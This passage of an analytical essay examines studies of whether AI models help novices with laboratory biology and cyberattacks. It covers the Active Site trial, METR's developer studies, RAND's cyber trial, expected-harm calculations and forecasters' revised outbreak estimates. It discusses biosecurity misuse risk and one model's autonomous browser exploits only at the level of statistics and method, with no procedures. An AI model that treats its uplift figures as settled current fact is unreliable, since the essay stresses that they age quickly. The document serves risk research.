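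Fifty of the 65 tasks came from real laboratory notebooks. The system received a request and a list of available materials and had to write a full plan. A simulator then carried out the plan, which passed only if it produced exactly the requested product. In the other 15 tasks, the system had to work out what to build to answer a scientific question.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 30.6% of the time across all the tasks. The other seven systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. On the 50 planning tasks alone, GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the time, and it failed 14 of them in all ten attempts.

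Many of the failed plans were mostly right. In one task, 38 of 39 submitted designs had the main components built correctly, but none included a control the experiment needed. In other tasks, a system chose components that were each suitable but could not be used together. Sivakumar and colleagues write that a molecular biologist would ordinarily anticipate several of the errors they found.

Wrong advice holds a novice back more than an expert because a novice usually can't recognise it. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 planning tasks at least once in ten attempts, so an expert who could recognise the correct plan would have one for 72% of the tasks. A novice who picked a plan at random would have a 27% chance of getting a correct one, however many plans the model wrote. Testing the plans in a laboratory would eventually reveal the mistakes, but Sivakumar and colleagues note that errors in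 this kind of work may take days or weeks to show up.

These scores don't contradict the finding that 2026 models have stopped making some of the old mistakes. The trial used a simplified task with 17 supplied pieces of DNA, whereas the benchmark allows 42 kinds of operation and includes many deliberately awkward constraints. A model could choose correctly every time in the trial and still fail most of the benchmark. The benchmark also limits a system to two hours and provides no lab results. The trial's participants received test results within a day and could take them back to the model, so a person and a model working together might recover from errors that would end an attempt on the benchmark.

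A future trial could separate the causes by adding two groups. One would get correct written instructions from an expert but no AI. If its members still failed, the obstacle would be in the hands-on work. The other would get the AI and a helper who was skilled at prompting but knew no biology. If its members did much better than people using the AI alone, the problem would be elicitation. With groups the size of Active Site's, the trial would need about 300 people and would still detect only large differences. Giving the extra help only for DNA assembly would be cheaper and would test the step where the evidence of wrong advice is strongest.

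## How quickly a null result goes out of date

A trial that separated these causes would take months to run and months more to publish, while AI developers kept releasing models. Active Site's laboratory work ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. The table tracks the ages of two tested models: Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released during the trial.

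| Date | Event | Age of Claude Opus 4 | Age of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | The trial begins | 1 month | Not yet released |
| 7 August 2025 | The AI group gets GPT-5 | 2.5 months | New |
| 18 August 2025 | The AI group gets Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 months | 11 days |
| 22 August 2025 | The trial ends | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 months | 3 months |
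| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the result | 9 months | 6 months |
| 6 November 2026 | Rodriguez and colleagues publish their study of the transcripts | 17 months | 15 months |

Participants could use GPT-5 in 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 in five, so they did more than two-thirds of their work with older models. In an account of the trial that METR published, co-author Luca Righetti counts four frontier models that launched while it was running. Anyone who cites the result in December 2026 is relying on evidence about models that are at least about 16 months old.

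According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November 2026 on an index of general capability kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, so an expiry date for a null result based on that trend would have been too late.

Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title and warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Active Site likewise calls the trial a "snapshot". People tend to drop the date when they shorten the finding to "AI doesn't help novices in the lab", which applies a result about a few models in one summer to AI in general.

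### What changes besides the model

Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was running, and published the current version of their paper in May 2026. One interviewee distinguished how well people can use AI for a task now from how well they would do if a developer released the model and they had a few years to get better at using it. People often confuse the two. A trial measures current performance, but later performance usually matters more for safety and is what a decision to release a model depends on.

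The difference between the two answers comes from several kinds of change, and they don't all push the measured uplift in the same direction.

| What changes | People with AI do | People with only the internet do | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models give better advice | Better | The same | Rises |
| Developers make models refuse more requests | Worse | The same | Falls |
| People become more skilled at using AI | Better | The same | Rises |
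| Other companies build specialised tools on the models | Better | The same | Rises |
| Ordinary search engines include AI answers | About the same | Better | Falls |
| People get out of practice at working without AI | The same | Worse | Rises |

A model can change without getting a new name. An interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity study saw the same model begin to refuse many more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. If such a change reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants get the new version before others, the comparison itself becomes doubtful. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

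Users' skill can change even if the model doesn't. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. The four-hour course in the Active Site trial was a small substitute for those six months. Righetti also notes that outside developers may need months to build useful software on top of a new model. Hong and colleagues give Biomni Lab, a specialised biology system, as an example of a tool that has appeared since their trial.

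The comparison group is the hardest part to keep constant. Active Site blocked AI summaries in search results, so its internet-only group used an internet that most people no longer have. Blocking the summaries keeps the comparison fixed and lets the trial measure everything that AI adds. Allowing them would be more realistic, but the trial would then measure only what a chatbot adds to search that already includes AI. In that case, measured uplift could fall to zero even as novices became far more capable.

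One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose 5% of novices can do a task using the internet without AI, and each of five generations of models adds 3 percentage points, so that 20% succeed with the fifth. If researchers always compare a new model with the previous one, the true uplift in each study will be only 3 points. Detecting the first step, from 5% to 8%, with 80% power in a one-sided test would take about 830 people per group, while comparing the fifth generation with the internet alone would take about 60. A series of honest studies could therefore all produce null results while the share of novices who succeed quadruples.

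The last row of the table is more speculative. People who rely on chatbots may search the web less skilfully than participants did in 2025. If so, assigning them to an internet-only group would exaggerate what AI adds. No uplift study has measured this effect in a laboratory, but software developers have begun to object to working without AI, and their objections damaged the best-known attempt to repeat a trial.

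### A trial that was repeated

METR's trial measured productivity, not misuse, but it is useful here because METR repeated it with newer tools and some of the same people. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. They listed the tasks in advance, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), although the developers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%.

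In August 2025, METR began a second study in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Study | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
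| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new estimates is statistically significant, but testing whether the effect changed requires comparing the two studies directly. The published intervals imply standard errors of 0.079 for the first study and 0.144 for the returning developers, on a logarithmic scale. The difference between the estimates is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.164. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was therefore about 31% lower than in the first study, with an interval from 5% to 50% lower. This calculation treats the two estimates as independent, although they are not quite, and the ten developers who came back may differ from the six who did not. Even so, the evidence that the effect changed is stronger than the evidence that AI made these developers faster in late 2025.

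METR distrusts its new estimates, mainly because they leave out some developers and tasks. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the study lost the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Studies underestimate the time AI saves when developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on one task in three and 5% on the others, for an average saving of about 17%. If developers withhold half of the tasks with the 40% saving, the average among the remaining tasks is 12%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison on those tasks, but they no longer represent all the work developers do.

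METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so it was hard to tell how long a task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" for how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing people and tasks could matter. Using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large gains, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole. Despite these caveats, some posts claimed that METR had now demonstrated an 18%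 boost, which Bowley (2026) corrected in *METR's developer productivity research*.

A repeat of the Active Site trial would avoid part of this problem because the researchers set the tasks, so participants couldn't withhold any. But it would still need people willing to spend eight weeks without AI. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, which probably ruled out few people in 2025 but might rule out more now. METR points out that this kind of selection gets worse when a study randomizes people instead of tasks, and Active Site has to randomize people because they can't unlearn a technique between tasks.

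Comparing different trials is a poor substitute for repeating the same one. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues had 96 Google engineers do a complex programming task, and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). METR's first study, within a year of that trial, found a much less favorable effect. This is more likely to be because the two studies differed in their participants, tasks and tools than because AI tools got much worse. Paradis and colleagues warned against assuming that their result would hold for other tools or at other times.

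### Newer evidence on misuse

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the study, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised its own laboratory studies in its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. AISI also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an LLM, and that models helped more with troubleshooting than PhD-level experts did.

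These findings don't show that Active Site's result had gone out of date, although they seem to contradict it. AISI published them before Active Site published its paper, and they concern different outcomes. Writing a workable protocol is one step towards carrying it out, and the one where a language model should help most. The finding that novices can succeed with an LLM also doesn't show how many would have succeeded without one. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet-only group passed cell culture, which many people would have called a hard task.

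Cybersecurity provides a clearer example of a result going out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks with or without AI. On the easiest of three complete attacks, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical experience, but the estimates for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. Refusals slowed down half of the people with AI.

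RAND published the study on 28 May 2026, when GPT-5, one of the newest models in it, was more than nine months old and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 15 months old. Six months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). That warning is about what models can do and doesn't measure how much they help unskilled people, but the two are becoming harder to separate. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by itself, for about $1,000 each. When a model can do a whole task alone, a trial in which people failed because they lacked the skill to use a model's advice has little bearing on the risk.

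### Findings that age slowly

A finding doesn't become false just because it is old. If novices fail because they contaminate their samples, and no chatbot can stop them from doing so, the null result will hold for later models too. Queen and Zou classed fewer than half of the findings they retested as expired. Discarding every result after six months would throw away much that is still true, and no slow, careful study could inform a decision.

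This argument is good when researchers know what caused the null result, but for the Active Site trial they know only partly. Wrong advice and mistakes at the bench both contributed. Newer models give wrong advice less often, and Jia and colleagues dispute how long bench mistakes would hold novices back. Anyone who relies on the null result today therefore needs to say which cause they think still keeps novices from succeeding, and why newer models have not removed it.

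A null result from a biology wet lab should last longer than one from a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). All the work in a cyberattack can take place on a computer, so a better model can remove any of the obstacles, whereas someone or something still has to handle the materials in a laboratory. Nobody has yet measured how much longer the wet-lab result lasts.

Parts of a single trial also go out of date at different speeds. In Active Site's trial, 5 of 76 people completed the core sequence with only the internet, a baseline that mainly shows how hard the work is rather than what AI can do. Righetti considers this baseline one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do. It should remain useful for years if future participants resemble those of 2025.

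Signs of benefit go out of date more slowly than signs of no benefit. New models rarely lose an ability, so if AI did speed up cell culture in 2025, it probably still does, unless developers have since blocked that kind of help. The upper limit on uplift, about 7 percentage points for the core sequence, applies only to the models that participants used, so uplift from newer models could be higher.

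### Regular trials and what to do between them

Righetti argues that a full trial for every new model is infeasible, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the price of the first trial. Most of the costs are fixed, so each trial could include several models.

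Active Site took almost eight months from the first session to publication. If trials started every six months and each took that long, the newest published result would always come from a trial that had begun 8 to 14 months earlier, or 11 months on average. Doubling the number of trials would reduce the average only to about 9.5 months, while publishing within a month of the last session, with two trials a year, would reduce it to about 6. Faster reporting would therefore keep the evidence more current than extra trials would, and it would probably cost less. Developers and governments could also see results before publication if the researchers agreed to share them.

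Running trials more often would not make each one more precise, and detecting a change between two trials is harder than detecting uplift in one. Suppose Active Site repeated its trial with the same number of people, and 5 in the internet-only group again completed the core sequence. The second trial would show significant uplift if 13 people in the AI group finished. About 16 would have to finish, four times as many as the first time, for the increase since 2025 to be significant in a one-sided test. A second null result would not show whether anything had changed.

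Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting participants and measure their performance as new models appear. This would remove the long wait for a new study to start, but few participants would use each model. If 300 people a year took part, half of them with AI, and a new leading model appeared every three months, about 37 people would start with each model, well below the roughly 250 per group needed to detect a doubling of Active Site's completion rate. The researchers would have to combine data from successive models and estimate a trend, which would show a steady rise better than a sudden jump after one release. They would also have to compare AI participants with internet-only participants from the same period, or changes in the internet would look like changes in the models.

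Benchmarks are much quicker than trials, since researchers can run them on a new model straight away. But only trials can show how benchmark scores relate to human performance, and so far there has been one large wet-lab trial. Researchers therefore can't convert a 2026 model's higher score into an expected number of successful novices. With results from two or three trials of models with different scores, they could begin to estimate that relationship.

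Until then, benchmarks are more useful for deciding whether an old null result is out of date. If a new model makes the same mistakes as the tested models on the steps where novices failed, the old result probably still applies. If it no longer makes them, the study is due to be repeated. The benchmark questions need to resemble bench work and be hard enough to tell models apart. Ellison and colleagues found that many existing biology questions are no longer hard enough. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced one candidate in November 2026, a set of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer than a written exam to the help a struggling novice needs, although the novice would first have to produce the data and think to show it to the model.

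Righetti's whole proposal is conditional on developers being able to reverse a release. If a company runs a model on its own servers and a later trial finds dangerous uplift, the company can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep it. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap in biology is similar, then by the time results on a closed model came out of a trial as slow as Active Site's, anyone could already download an equally capable model.

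## How large an effect must be to matter, and how far a null should move a risk estimate

The Active Site trial could not rule out a gain of up to about 7 percentage points from mid-2025 models. Whether a gain of that size, or a much smaller one, is tolerable depends on how much harm it would add, so the smallest effect that matters has to come from an estimate of harm rather than from statistics.

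### Expected harm from a small uplift

The simplest estimate multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success.

Suppose people attempt an attack ten times a year, each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The expected harm is 10 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. An attack would succeed only about once in 1,000 years, so in almost every year nobody would die.

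Now suppose an AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, which is about Hong and colleagues' best estimate for a typical laboratory task. The probability of success rises only from 0.01% to 0.014%, but expected harm rises to 1,400 deaths a year. If a successful attack killed five people instead of a million, the same uplift would add 0.002 deaths a year. A small uplift therefore matters mainly when the damage is extreme.

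Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, had already worked out a fuller version of this calculation for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He multiplies six factors: how many people have the education and money, what share of them could do the laboratory work, what share would get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, what share would try in a given year, how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. Without AI uplift, he puts the chance of such an epidemic at about 0.15% a year and expected deaths at about 2,000 a year.

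Because the factors multiply, a 1.4-fold increase in laboratory success would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 2,800. At the ends of Hong and colleagues' credible interval, 0.74 and 2.62, expected deaths would fall by about 500 or rise by about 3,200. These figures only illustrate scale, because they apply an estimate for a single task to all of the laboratory work and assume that amateurs and PhD biologists gain equally.

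No trial could directly measure an effect this small. Righetti guesses that about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field could do the laboratory work without AI. A one-sided test with 80% power to detect an increase from 1% to 1.4% would need about 9,200 people in each group.

### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

In this calculation, expected harm grows in proportion to uplift, so there is no threshold below which uplift is harmless. Setting a limit requires comparing the added harm with the burden of preventing it.

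Suppose safeguards eliminate the uplift entirely and cost society $1 billion a year, including the value of the legitimate answers they block. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. The table shows the smallest uplift that would justify the cost of the safeguards, using his central estimate of the harm without AI and each end of his 90% range.

| Expected deaths a year without AI uplift | Smallest uplift that justifies spending $1 billion a year |
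|---|---|
| 146 | 1.8-fold |
| 2,000 | 1.06-fold |
| 35,000 | 1.003-fold |

An uplift of 1.4 would justify the safeguards in the second and third cases but not in the first. Whether the safeguards are justified depends far more on the baseline harm, which nobody knows well, than on whether the true uplift is 1.2 or 1.6.

Righetti's own threshold is much higher. He would want a trial in which AI enables an additional 10 percentage points of people with STEM bachelor's degrees to complete a full virus-production procedure within three months. From a base of 1%, that would be an elevenfold increase. If AI also helped people write workable operational plans, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work.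 Their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

A 10-point gain is therefore a sign of a dramatic change in risk, but a much smaller gain could still justify some precautions. The higher threshold is useful because a trial can test it. Active Site's interval excludes a 10-point gain on its core sequence, which consisted of separate and partly simplified tasks. The same models seem even less likely to produce a 10-point gain on Righetti's harder procedure, though people would have three months for it instead of eight weeks.

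### When later steps block success

Sceptics can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that a gain in the laboratory leads to more harm. An attacker must also complete many steps that the trial left out. If most attempts fail at those steps, getting a few more people through the laboratory stage may not increase harm.

In a hypothetical 1,000 attempts, 10 people finish the laboratory work without AI, and 2 of them complete every later stage. With AI, 14 people finish the laboratory work, which is a 1.4-fold uplift at that stage.

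| How the 4 additional people do afterwards | Average number of complete successes | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|
| As well as the first 10 (20% succeed) | 2.8 | 1.4-fold |
| Worse (5% succeed) | 2.2 | 1.1-fold |
| All fail | 2 | None |

The first row holds because difficult later steps reduce the number of successes with and without AI by the same proportion, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio falls only if the people whom AI helped are more likely to fail later than the people who didn't need its help. That is plausible, because someone who needed a chatbot to get through the laboratory work may have less of the judgement that later steps require.

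Small improvements at several steps can also multiply into a larger one. If AI gives a 1.4-fold improvement at each of three steps, the overall uplift is 1.4³, or about 2.7. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single technical step would block every attempt. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that weakening two at once does more damage than weakening either alone.

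A large ratio can also add little risk when the starting probability is tiny. Suppose an attack that would kill a million people is attempted ten times a year. If AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, but only from 1 in a million to 10 in a million, it adds 90 expected deaths a year. The 1.4-fold uplift in the first example added 400, so someone comparing only the ratios would rank the two the wrong way round.

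The larger weakness of the expected-harm argument is that people have to guess most of its inputs. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. He also notes that researchers who used similar models of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions. The arithmetic can show which assumptions make a small uplift important, but establishing whether they are true requires other evidence.

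A trial also measures only one of the three quantities, the probability of success. The number of attempts might change too, if people who would never have tried become confident that a chatbot will help them. Righetti doubles the rate at which people without PhDs make an attempt in his AI scenario. Researchers can't observe a change like this when they recruit paid volunteers and give them harmless tasks.

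### Four times more accurate, or 12 points more accurate

The study by Zhang and colleagues appeared eight days after the Active Site paper and seemed to contradict it. Its headline multiplier of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The underlying accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology questions and problems. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered the written questions in six of the sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI on long computing problems, usually one each, with up to 13 hours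 for the longest.

Results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 |
| Questions on practical work with pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 |
| One of three coding problems | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

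The virology questions have the largest ratio but the smallest absolute gain of the three. AI raised the success rate on the coding problem from below half to above half, whereas people with AI still got nearly three in four virology questions wrong.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with help from several chatbots, mainly criticizes the low base rates, arguing that the multiplier stops sounding impressive once readers see that absolute competence remained low. This is a fair criticism of the headline but a little hard on the participants, because the questions were difficult and most of the multiple-choice ones required people to pick out every correct statement. Experts with only the internet scored 22.2% on the virology questions, less than the novices with AI.

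Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Some of that advantage could come from extra time, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

The blog post also objects that only the long virology problem was clearly relevant to misuse, and AI gave no significant benefit there. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so the internet-only group didn't have to find it, and because they accidentally left out part of the instructions. Both the lack of a significant benefit on this problem and the large benefits on the other tasks are therefore weak evidence about whether AI helps with dangerous work.

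Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past its safeguards. This figure comes from an LLM's search of participants' written comments for complaints, so it includes everyone who didn't mention a problem. *Novice Uplift?* argues that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger a refusal. If so, the figure is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a dangerous request.

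The small number of people also limits how far the result generalises. The ten people who answered the written questions were mostly paid in-house staff, and some participants had experience testing language models. The ten answered many questions, so their own improvement is fairly certain, but ten people can't represent novices in general.

For risk, the two February 2026 studies concern different parts of the same chain. *From Protocol to Pipette* reads them together as evidence that the knowledge barrier is falling faster than the physical skill barrier. Correct answers tripled in one study, but completed projects evidently didn't rise at that rate in the other. Active Site's participants had many of the same models, and even the upper end of the interval for the ratio on their core sequence was only 2.62.

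They might do so if someone else did the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* points to an untested case in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The *in silico* gains would then matter more, and the bench failures in the Active Site trial less.

### Updating on four successes in 77

An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the result of the Active Site trial should change their belief about uplift. They multiply the probability they gave each possibility before the trial by the probability of the data if that possibility were true, then rescale the products so that they add up to 100%.

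Suppose that the true completion rate with only the internet is exactly 6.6%, the rate in the trial. If the AI makes no difference, each of the 77 people in the AI group also has a 6.6% chance, and the probability of exactly four completions is

C(77, 4) × 0.066⁴ × 0.934⁷³ ≈ 0.18,

where C(77, 4), about 1.35 million, is the number of ways to choose which four people succeed. The probability is low because many other counts are also possible. What matters is how it compares with the probabilities under other assumptions.

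The next table applies the rule to two invented observers. One thinks all four possibilities are equally likely. The other expects a large uplift and gives a 50% probability to the median forecast of 27%.

| True completion rate with AI | Probability of exactly 4 in 77 | Undecided observer: before → after | Observer expecting large uplift: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (no effect) | 0.18 | 25% → 70% | 5% → 40% |
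| 10% (about 1.5-fold) | 0.06 | 25% → 25% | 15% → 42% |
| 13.2% (doubled) | 0.013 | 25% → 5% | 30% → 18% |
| 27% (the forecast) | Less than 1 in a million | 25% → almost 0% | 50% → almost 0% |

Both observers have to give up the 27% forecast, but they still disagree about smaller effects. The second observer now thinks there is a 60% chance of some uplift, and the count doesn't make that unreasonable. The result is enough to shift an opinion but not to settle whether there is any uplift, because it is about three times as likely with no effect as with a true rate of 10%.

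The calculation is too confident because it treats the internet-only rate as known, when that rate comes from only five completions. With the rate fixed at 6.6%, the data favour no effect over a doubling by about 13 to 1. If we instead use the best-fitting internet-only rate under each hypothesis, which is about 4% for a doubling, the ratio falls to about 2.6 to 1. This doesn't weaken the case against 27%, which depends only on the AI group's count.

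The table also leaves out the possibility that AI hindered people, and all the evidence from individual tasks. Hong and colleagues' pooled model uses that evidence and gives a 78% probability that AI had a positive effect on completing the core sequence, with a best estimate of 1.32. This differs from the first observer's 70% probability of no effect partly because the model uses more data and partly because the starting assumptions differ. The first observer started with a 25% probability that the effect was exactly zero, whereas the pooled model spreads its probability over a continuous range of effects and gives exactly zero no special weight.

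### What forecasters did with the result

These calculations concern uplift in one laboratory. To learn how such a result affects estimates of the risk itself, Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Group | Predicted completion, internet only | Predicted completion, with AI |
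|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI. They predicted a ratio of 1.3, smaller than the superforecasters' 2. The groups were small, so the ranking could partly be luck, though it held in more than three-quarters of the samples the researchers simulated from the data.

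Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

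The survey also asked about hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026. If 5% of participants succeeded with AI, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the estimate was 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. Forecasters thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the overall risk, because many large outbreaks would not involve novices using AI.

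### Whether the update was the right size

Lowering the estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% removes a third of the risk, which is arguably too much. If a third of the original 0.3% came from novices using AI, the new figure would be justified only if the trial showed that this part of the risk was zero. If the trial justified only halving that part, the estimate would still be 0.25%. The definition of an outbreak also includes laboratory accidents and releases by trained scientists, and the trial had almost no bearing on either. The forecasts were also for 2028, while the trial tested models from mid-2025.

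The trial could also justify a larger change in the risk estimate. Many forecasters had expected a gain of about 15 percentage points, and the result contradicted that. On their own hypothetical scale, lowering the success rate with AI from 25% to 5% cuts the risk by more than half, from 0.7% to 0.3%. The internet-only group also did worse than they had expected, which is a reason to worry less about novices, with or without AI.

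How far a person should move their risk estimate therefore depends on how much of it rested on large novice uplift. Someone who feared an outbreak mainly because they expected 27% of the AI group to succeed should cut their estimate sharply, while someone who expected little uplift, or worried mainly about accidents, should hardly change theirs. The responses varied, as one would expect from people with different reasons for their estimates, and the 30 who didn't move were not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

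The trial results may not explain the whole shift. Before answering again, forecasters saw both the results and one another's predictions, and their estimates moved closer together. Some may have moved towards the group. Without a comparison group that saw the other forecasts but not the trial results, we can't separate the two influences.

In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming LLMs had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. That fivefold increase is a larger change than the later group made after a trial of physical work, when it divided its risk estimate by 1.5.

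The two surveys had different participants and questions, so the comparison is rough. But the difference in size is defensible, because a null result goes out of date sooner than a demonstrated capability. It would be harder to defend raising an estimate because of benchmark scores and then not lowering it after learning that those scores had not led to much success in a laboratory. Righetti makes this point in the account METR published. He thinks the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone, but warns that trials may underestimate what models can do in real conditions, and so can't be the only basis for an assessment.

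The forecasts for future trials are harder to accept. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the internet-only rate stayed at 6.6%, these figures would mean almost no uplift in 2026 and about 1.7-fold uplift in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range describes how closely the forecasters agreed, and it is narrower than the variation chance alone would produce in a group of 77.

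The forecasts are so low that forecasters seem to have anchored on the observed 5.2%. The trial was a good reason to abandon 27% as an estimate for 2025, but it provides little evidence about the rate of improvement. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. Models from 2026 have also stopped making some of the mistakes that held back participants in DNA assembly, so a forecast of almost no uplift in 2026 looks too low, though only a repeat of the trial can show by how much.

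### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think the trial should have studied experts instead of novices. Experts know which questions to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. On this view, trained people may have had dangerous help for years by the time a trial detects uplift among novices. Past attackers have often had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a US Army biodefence researcher.

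The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Righetti's estimates let us compare the two considerations. The last column of the table multiplies the number of people who could do the laboratory work by the share who would try in a given year. It leaves out obstacles outside the laboratory.

| Group | People worldwide with enough money | Able to do the laboratory work: without AI uplift → with it | Capable people who would try each year: without → with |
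|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 30,000 → 60,000 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| STEM bachelors | 20 million | 200,000 → 2.2 million | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 200,000 → 2 million | 0.002 → 0.040 |

Without AI, PhD biologists make up about half of the capable people who would try, despite being a tiny share of the population, but in the scenario with AI they make up only about a tenth. So the critics have a good case about who is dangerous now, but most of the risk AI adds comes from the much larger groups with less training. This conclusion depends on Righetti's guess that a PhD biologist is ten times as likely to try as someone with a STEM bachelor's degree without AI, and five times as likely with it. If the true ratios were much higher, experts would remain the main concern.

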